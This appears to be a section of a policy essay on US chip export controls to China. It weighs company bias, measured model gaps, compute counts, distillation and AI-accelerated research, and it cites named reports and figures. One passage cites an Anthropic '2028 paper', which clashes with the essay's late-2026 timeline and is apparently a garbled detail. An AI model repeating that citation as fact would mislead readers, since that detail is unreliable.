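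Researchers can roughly measure how strongly funding affects medical research, because companies fund many studies of their own products and others fund the rest. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 in every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 in every 100 industry studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

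The industry studies did at least as well as the independent ones on the usual checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something those checks don't cover, perhaps the choice of what to compare the product with. The reviewers also found that conclusions matched results less often in industry studies than in independent ones.

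Two other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. This may be partly because companies pay the full cost when they are confident a product works. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of additives to infant formula, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 80 percent of its industry trials reached positive conclusions, compared with 64 percent of those with other funding. The ratio between these rates, 1.26, is close to Cochrane's. With only 11 trials in the independent group, the review could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

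These numbers do not apply directly to lobbying. A drug trial has a control group and usually a plan written in advance, while a company's policy paper has neither, so the paper's bias could well be larger. Cochrane's finding about conclusions still suggests trusting a company's data more than its summary of them. For example, Anthropic turned an upper limit on Huawei's output into a prediction, and Huang cited the fifty-fold improvement in Nvidia's systems as a sign that chips matter less than people think.

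Money can also affect who is available to disagree. Ding writes that many of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to. If he is right, readers should also partly discount what some seemingly disinterested experts say. But this is itself an argument from bias, and Ding names nobody who kept quiet for that reason.

### Looking for the interest in the details

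A company can also use its influence to bend a good policy in its own favour. Yandle became interested in this while reviewing federal regulations for the government. He had expected companies to welcome the removal of costly rules, but some feared losing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he concluded that companies often want rules that protect them from competition, and do best when those rules address a genuine public concern. The bootleggers of the title profited from Sunday closing laws that Baptists supported, but their profits did not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

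In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he added that the commercial party usually cares more about a rule's details than its principle. Bootleggers supported a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but would not have supported a ban on drinking it. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. The law pleased most environmental groups. It also pleased producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because it gave power companies less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. A limit on emissions would have served the same purpose without favouring eastern producers.

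Yandle's clues include rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, and rules that are stricter for newcomers than for established companies. Both help in judging proposals about AI models. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon measures a result. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model prescribes a technology, and only closed models can be withdrawn. Amodei has asked for tests. According to Kahn, Sacks fears regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with. Once there is a bill, people can check its text to see whether that fear is justified.

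The three chip bills mostly burden companies that make or export chips and chipmaking machines, so they leave less room for a hidden favour to Anthropic. A favour would have been easier to hide in the GAIN AI Act, which gave American buyers first claim on chips.

Nvidia, too, has principled allies in the universities and startups that defend open models. Officials should be just as suspicious of a performance limit that falls slightly above the next chip Nvidia has designed for China. To show that either company had shaped a rule for its own benefit, a critic would need evidence such as a lobbyist's draft that was copied into a bill, or a clause with a commercial effect and no plausible security purpose.

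### Which claims depend on a company's word

The discount matters more for some premises than for others. The table sorts each side's main premises by who holds the evidence.

| Premise | Who uses it | Where the evidence is | Weight of the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories make far less computing power | Anthropic | Accounts, roadmaps and inspection of the chips | Very little |
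| More compute makes better models | Anthropic | Published experiments | Very little |
| More compute speeds up research | Anthropic | Mostly labs' internal records | Large |
| AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic | Mostly labs' internal records | Very large |
| Distillation keeps Chinese models close | Anthropic | American account logs and Chinese training records | Very large |
| Armies can use new models within weeks | Anthropic | Armies' own experience | Small, since Anthropic is no expert |
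| Many slow chips can replace fewer fast ones | Nvidia | Engineering tests | Very little |
| Developers who leave Nvidia's platform are hard to win back | Nvidia | Customers and Nvidia's sales records | Moderate |
| American customers get the chips they order | Nvidia | Nvidia's order book | Very large |

Where outsiders can check a premise, they have little reason to care who stated it. Epoch AI could compare Anthropic's spending on compute with that of two Chinese developers without relying on Anthropic's policy papers. The discount applies mostly to the premises about faster research and distillation, which also distinguish the compounding-lead argument from an ordinary case for keeping a valuable resource from an adversary. Without the claims that rest on the labs' word, the figures on chips would still support the claim of a steady American advantage, but there would be much less reason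 to expect it to grow.

Even Anthropic has only part of the evidence on distillation. It can tell from its logs that someone collected millions of answers from Claude, but not how much those answers improved a Chinese model. In its July statement, Anthropic asserted without giving a calculation that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier. The Chinese developers know more about the effect than Anthropic does, but they have an obvious reason to play it down.

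Huang's claims vary just as much in how easily others can check them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang nearly lost his composure when pressed* gives CloudMatrix, a large cluster of Huawei chips, as an example for his argument that many slow chips will do. Engineers can test that argument by measuring how fast such a system trains a model and how often it breaks down. His claim that Mythos needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of compute is harder to check. Anthropic knows the amount, and Huang did not explain how he knew it.

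Anthropic applies the same kind of discount to others. Its 2028 paper dismisses claims by Chinese officials and state media that the controls are futile, on the grounds that they are probably trying to influence Washington, but accepts Chinese executives' statements that a chip shortage is holding them back. This is reasonable up to a point, because an executive who admits that the controls hurt gives the United States a reason to keep them. But executives also have to explain to investors why their models are behind, and blaming a chip shortage looks better than admitting a lack of ideas.

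Agreement between Anthropic and Nvidia can be informative, provided that at least one of them loses by agreeing. Both say that China has excellent AI researchers. That claim suits both Anthropic, which warns of a dangerous competitor, and Nvidia, which argues that China will succeed anyway. Both have also said that those researchers are short of compute. The second claim deserves more weight because it weakens Nvidia's case for selling them chips.

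### What disclosure and audits could repair

When a speaker discloses an interest, listeners learn that they should discount the claim, but they get no new evidence about it. Anyone can see from Anthropic's prospectus that the company makes money from closed models, but not how much AI speeds up its research.

An outside auditor could measure how much AI speeds up a lab's research, for example by taking a few hundred research tasks, letting staff use AI on a random half of them, and comparing how long the two halves took. The measurement would have to include the whole job. Suppose a project needs ten days of programming and ten days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI cuts the programming to four days, programming goes 2.5 times as fast, but the project takes 14 days instead of 20, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. A lab could truthfully report the 2.5 figure, and a senator could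 easily mistake it for the speedup of research as a whole.

For distillation, an auditor could check Anthropic's account logs under a promise of confidentiality, then train two copies of a model, one with Claude's answers and one without. This would give a better idea of how much copying helps, though not of what Moonshot did. For Nvidia, the auditor could check the order book to see whether American customers waited while chips went to China.

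The auditor's independence would matter as much as the access. Industry-funded drug studies passed most of the usual checks and still favoured their sponsors, so the auditor, rather than the company hiring it, would need to decide what to measure, and it would need to be free to publish results the company disliked. Amodei has already promised outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have, and the company could extend it to records of how fast its research is progressing.

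No audit can verify a forecast, such as Anthropic's prediction of a 12-to-24-month lead or Huang's that Chinese chip factories will advance. But Anthropic and Nvidia could publish dated predictions, for example of Huawei's output in 2027 or of how many months behind the best Chinese model will be. If Nvidia's predictions proved more accurate than those of the controls' supporters, officials would have good reason to trust its next ones more, however much it stood to gain from being believed.

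## What evidence from outside the labs shows

Government institutes and independent researchers have repeatedly measured how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Most of their estimates fall between four and eight months, and they show no clear widening. If a lead in compute compounds, the gap should have begun to widen by 2026, because American developers have had far more chips for years and AI now does a growing share of their research.

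### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single index of capability. It found that American companies have built every frontier model by that index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures run to about December 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, borrows its method from school exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, then estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

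chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In May, CAISI (2026) used this method to compare 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

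On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared only two months behind. On mathematics competitions with published questions, V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable.

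Chinese models released later in 2026 did better. In July, CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), about as capable as an American model six months older. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on cyberattack skills, though CAISI found it much weaker on a private programming test.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The institute warned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps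 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. When tested on turning known Chrome flaws into working attacks, it never gained full control in 41 tries, while the best American models did so in about 20. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

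Other estimates vary more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put China three to 12 months behind in *Red Lines* (2026). Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was six months behind overall, and at least four months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap and that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

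The gap looks even smaller in percentages. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the best American model a lead of 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily reported that it was around 3 percent by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But a lead of a few percent can mean very different things, because two models that both score above 95 on an easy test will have similar scores however far apart they are on harder work.

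### Whether the gap is widening

The gap between Chinese and American models, measured in months, is not clearly widening. Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models is a reasonable stand-in for China and the United States, because Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI found in May that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026, up from an average of three months in an earlier version of the comparison. In UK AISI's cyber tests, the gap narrowed.

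The four-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI also reports the gap as 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI calculates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes about seven months. These estimates differ because companies release models at intervals. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching a Chinese model to the next American model above or below it can make the gap look too short or too long, and that fitting a smooth line through each country's models avoids this problem.

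As in the toy model, a constant gap in months can mean a growing gap in ability. Before September 2024 the best models gained 6 points a year, so a seven-month lead equalled 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lead equals about 8. Mowshowitz similarly thinks K3 is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, but that "the months are denser now".

American companies may also have better models than anyone outside has tested. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said the gap "may in fact be widening" for this reason, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. CAISI compares publicly released models, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A hidden lead would matter a lot for the compounding argument because a lab can use an unreleased model in its own research.

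The published measurements are therefore moderate evidence against the claim that the lead is already compounding. They are more consistent with a follower that learns from the leader than with one that learns nothing. They are not decisive, because Chinese companies could legally buy slightly weakened Nvidia chips until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and a chip shortage takes time to affect models.

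### Counting China's chips

The evidence on compute is more favourable to Anthropic. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, and ChinaTalk compares this with its estimate that China can use about 2.8 million, equal to 14 percent of that total. The low and high ends of ChinaTalk's range would put China's share at 9 and 24 percent.

A second ChinaTalk writer tried to check the total by adding up the work China's AI industry does rather than the chips it has. The result was also about 2.8 million, though the two writers had not shared their numbers beforehand. ChinaTalk concedes that the second method involved a lot of guessing and that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The agreement therefore makes a very large error somewhat less likely but does not narrow the range much.

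China's domestic production is the best-documented part of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028. This is close to McGuire's forecast, on which Anthropic relied. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) acknowledged that Chinese chips had been improving in both computing power and data transfer, but thought that major bottlenecks remained.

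Smuggling is harder to count. Epoch AI bases its estimate largely on indictments and news reports, which cover only the smugglers someone has caught or noticed. The estimate is somewhat higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, though each falls within the others' margins of error. As another check, Epoch AI looked at trade records and found them consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. At $30,000 to $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, $3 billion would buy 75,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that China would need to come close to the big American cloud companies.

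Rented chips are the largest uncertainty. Cloud companies based in the United States own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, but they do not publish how much capacity Chinese customers rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. If Chinese companies rented an extra 5 percent of those 16 million, they would gain 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's entire estimate for smuggling. Before the November 2026 rule, stopping all smuggling could therefore have left China's largest foreign supply unaffected.

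### How much of the shortage the controls cause

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese developers were short of compute because of both the controls and a lack of money (Chan, 2026). Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even if the United States lifted every control, Chinese companies could not buy as many chips as their American competitors.

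Chinese executives put more weight on the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American compute might be ten to a hundred times China's. He said OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years at 20 percent at most.

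Tang and Lin have interests too. Tang's company had just gone public in Hong Kong, and both men needed someone to keep paying for chips. Lin's account of where the chips went is still useful because it describes how a shortage would slow research in particular, since a company can postpone experiments but has to serve its paying customers right away.

### How much AI speeds up research

The best-known outside measurement found that AI slowed programmers down. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and even afterwards they believed it had reduced it by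 20 percent.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. The true time savings were probably larger, because many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI presumably helped most with those tasks.

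Both trials are too old to show how AI affects research at the end of 2026. Current models can finish jobs that take a skilled person more than a day, which the models of early 2025 could not. But the programmers misjudged their own speed, so a lab's report that its staff feel several times as productive is poor evidence that they are, unless someone has timed the work.

Another sign of acceleration would be models improving faster. Epoch AI's index began rising faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It has risen in a straight line since then, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score in April 2026 fell almost exactly on that line. If AI had been speeding up research more each month, the line should have curved upwards. UK AISI did see faster progress in April in the cyber skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Cyber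 skills are a narrower measure than Epoch's index, but AISI's results include a model that was not on general sale.

Outsiders had not clearly detected a strong feedback loop by the spring of 2026, but that does not rule one out in late 2026. The labs have more recent evidence that they have not published.

### Whether too few chips would stall the loop

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 experiments at once. If AI gives it the equivalent of 10,000 researchers but no more chips, it will have ten times as many ideas but can still run only 1,000 experiments at once. Progress speeds up only if the extra researchers can choose better experiments or learn more from each one.

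Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI labs can substitute researchers for chips. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from figures on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce chips with more researchers, but if it is near zero, the lab needs both in fixed proportions. Their main method gave 2.58, but they got about zero when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. With four companies and ten years of data, they could not tell which assumption was right.

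Having more chips helps the leading country whether or not researchers can replace experiments. If they can, AI can set off a rapid feedback loop, and the country with more chips can run more AI researchers. If they cannot, the number of experiments limits progress, and the country with more chips can run more experiments. Its lead is then large but does not compound in the way Anthropic describes. This second case supports export controls but weakens the claim that a small lead turns into a lasting one.

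Research on where better algorithms come from also suggests that large labs have an advantage. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested individual improvements on small models and added estimates for untested ones, but could explain a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from improvements that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A developer with few chips gains less from such an improvement and may not notice that it works.

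Gradient Flow's commentary *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* judges the American lead in coding agents to be large and not closing. It argues that chip shortages slow each round of testing and that these delays compound. The argument is plausible, but on the government tests GLM-5.2 matched models only four to six months older, so the delays had not yet added up to much.

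### How much leaks to followers

The transformer also shows how fast ideas can spread. Google's researchers published it in 2017, and every major developer in both countries now uses it. Chinese developers have published important methods of their own. Chan cites DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts and which Zhipu has adopted. As many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were from China in 2022. American companies now publish less than they once did, so a larger share of openly published methods may now come from China.

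Distillation can take very little compute. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) collected 1,000 problems with reasoning written out by a Google model and trained an Alibaba model on them for 26 minutes using 16 H100s. The resulting model beat OpenAI's first reasoning model on competition mathematics by up to 27 percent. Distillation brought out this ability quickly, but it did not replace the much larger amount of compute Alibaba had already used to train the strong original model.

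The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes a stronger view. In a joint report published in November, it found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones. The committee could gather information that private researchers cannot, but part of its report is classified, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence. Its members are also politicians recommending action against China.

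Chan told Congress that distillation was a serious problem that the government should help prevent, but that it did not fully explain China's progress. He said distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise as real. Both accounts could be true, because "much" and "not fully" could both describe any share from a fifth to four-fifths.

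K3's results were uneven, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why it was so weak at cyberattacks. A company that distills a closed model gets only the answers that model gives, and American developers train their public models to refuse many requests for attacks. But K3 could also be weak at cyberattacks because Moonshot gave priority to ordinary programming. Nobody has published the controlled training experiment that would settle how much distillation matters, and therefore how much chip controls can achieve on their own.

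### Critics with no chips to sell

Chan supports export controls, which he called "a critical policy tool", but he thinks the United States relies on them too much. He told the committee that the controls had slowed China in the near term but might speed up its chipmaking later. His evidence is more detailed than Huang's, and he earns nothing from chip sales.

Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own chips. Chinese chipmakers hoped to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. They lack the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, so they pass each wafer through older machines several times, which ruins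 more chips and raises costs. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of such a machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

The controls clearly gave China a stronger reason to do all this, but Chan notes that China had already set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. Selling China more Nvidia chips now would probably not slow Huawei down much. If Huawei can already sell every chip its factories make, its output depends on machines and materials, and competition would mainly affect its prices. Competition would hurt Huawei more once its factories could make more chips than Chinese customers wanted.

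A separate worry is lost leverage. Washington has some influence over a country that depends on American chips because it could cut off the supply. Chan warns that Chinese developers and chipmakers are now building a closed system that excludes American technology. Once that system is complete, threatening to withhold chips will no longer work. But if the United States never carries out the threat, China gets the chips in the meantime. Huawei has also made its new chip more compatible with Nvidia's software, so Chinese developers could leave Nvidia more easily than Huang's argument assumes.

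Chan's main point is that China's leaders want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government more than they want to build the most powerful model, and that China has advantages in doing so. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and one Chinese company, Unitree, made over 5,000 humanoid robots that year. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. If prosperity and power depend on how widely a country uses AI, a lead of a few months at the frontier may matter little.

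Low prices help Chinese models spread. CNAS found them up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American models on OpenRouter. In UK AISI's simulated attack, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Williams (2026) warns that America's strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper models.

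But wide use also requires chips. A hospital cannot run a model without them, so the controls also slow adoption inside China. They do much less to slow adoption elsewhere, where customers can run a downloaded Chinese model on American hardware. Chan would therefore put more effort into electricity supply, American open-weight models and compute for universities, none of which conflicts with export controls.

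American Action Forum reaches a similar conclusion from history. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. The restrictions delayed the Soviet Union but did not stop it from getting the technology. The think tank also says that compliance is expensive and that allies with looser rules let their companies take the sales American companies lose. It recommends treating the controls as a way to slow China, which Chan also says they can do. These critics' real disagreement with Anthropic is over timing, which again determines whether a delay is enough.

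### Who pays the experts

Several institutions that supply evidence for the controls share a funder. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main donors to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gave $55 million to set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. It gave the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, more than $15 million in 2023, according to Politico. It has also funded CNAS, the Institute for Progress and Epoch AI.

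People also move between these organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, now runs RAND. He was an early trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, and stepped down in 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, joined the same trust in 2025. Chhabra and Buchanan were both at CSET before they worked with Anthropic.

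These ties do not show that anyone wrote what a funder wanted. CSET opened two years before Anthropic existed, so its funder had no stake in the company to protect at the time. More likely, people who were already worried about powerful AI responded by funding research on it, taking jobs in the field and starting a company. But people who share a funder and an outlook may also share mistakes, so five reports from this circle are weaker evidence than five from unconnected researchers. Anthropic's staff are also becoming major donors, which could make institutes that hope for grants reluctant to offend them.

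Sceptics also have ties. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which argues that the controls have helped Huawei and hurt American firms, takes money from large technology companies. CSIS and CNAS accept corporate donations too. The Washington Post reported that Brookings took at least $300,000 from a Huawei subsidiary between 2012 and 2018, years before Chan testified. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which both enforces the controls and promotes American AI, so it might have an interest in finding Chinese models well behind.

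Cochrane could compare drug trials by sponsor because there were thousands of them. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for chip policy, and there are probably too few studies for one. On factual questions, the findings show no obvious pattern by funder. Epoch AI, which has had grants from Moskovitz's organisation, reported a smaller gap than CAISI. METR, which comes from the same community that warns about fast AI progress, published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for a 2023 report and found that more of them saw talent than compute as the main constraint on their work. Chan co-wrote a RAND report on Chinese AI policy before giving his measured testimony, and Fedasiuk, who says China has caught up, used to work at CSET.

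This is only a weak test of bias, because supporters of the controls can cite a large gap as a sign that the controls are working and a small one as a sign that China is dangerously close. An organisation's policy recommendations follow its funding more closely than its measurements do. The Institute for Progress wants strict controls, and the foundation that technology companies support wants looser ones. As with drug trials, it makes sense to trust these organisations' data more than their conclusions.

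### A verdict on each premise

| Premise | Verdict on the outside evidence |
|---|---|
| The United States has far more compute than China | Well supported, though nobody knows how much China rents |
| The controls cause China's shortage | Partly supported, since Chinese companies also have much less money |
| More compute speeds up research | Supported, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| AI speeds up AI research | Likely by late 2026, but outsiders have no up-to-date measurement |
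| The lead is compounding | Not visible in months, though each month of lead is now worth more |
| Distillation keeps China close | Partly supported, with its share of the progress unknown |
| Controls will speed up China's own chipmaking | Supported, but probably too slowly to offset the shortage before 2028 |

The fifth premise matters most to Anthropic's argument but has the weakest evidence. A CAISI test showing Chinese models 12 months behind in 2027, up from six to eight in 2026, would be the first good evidence from outside the labs that the lead had begun to compound. If the gap were still about six months despite the tighter rules on rented chips, that would be strong evidence against the premise.
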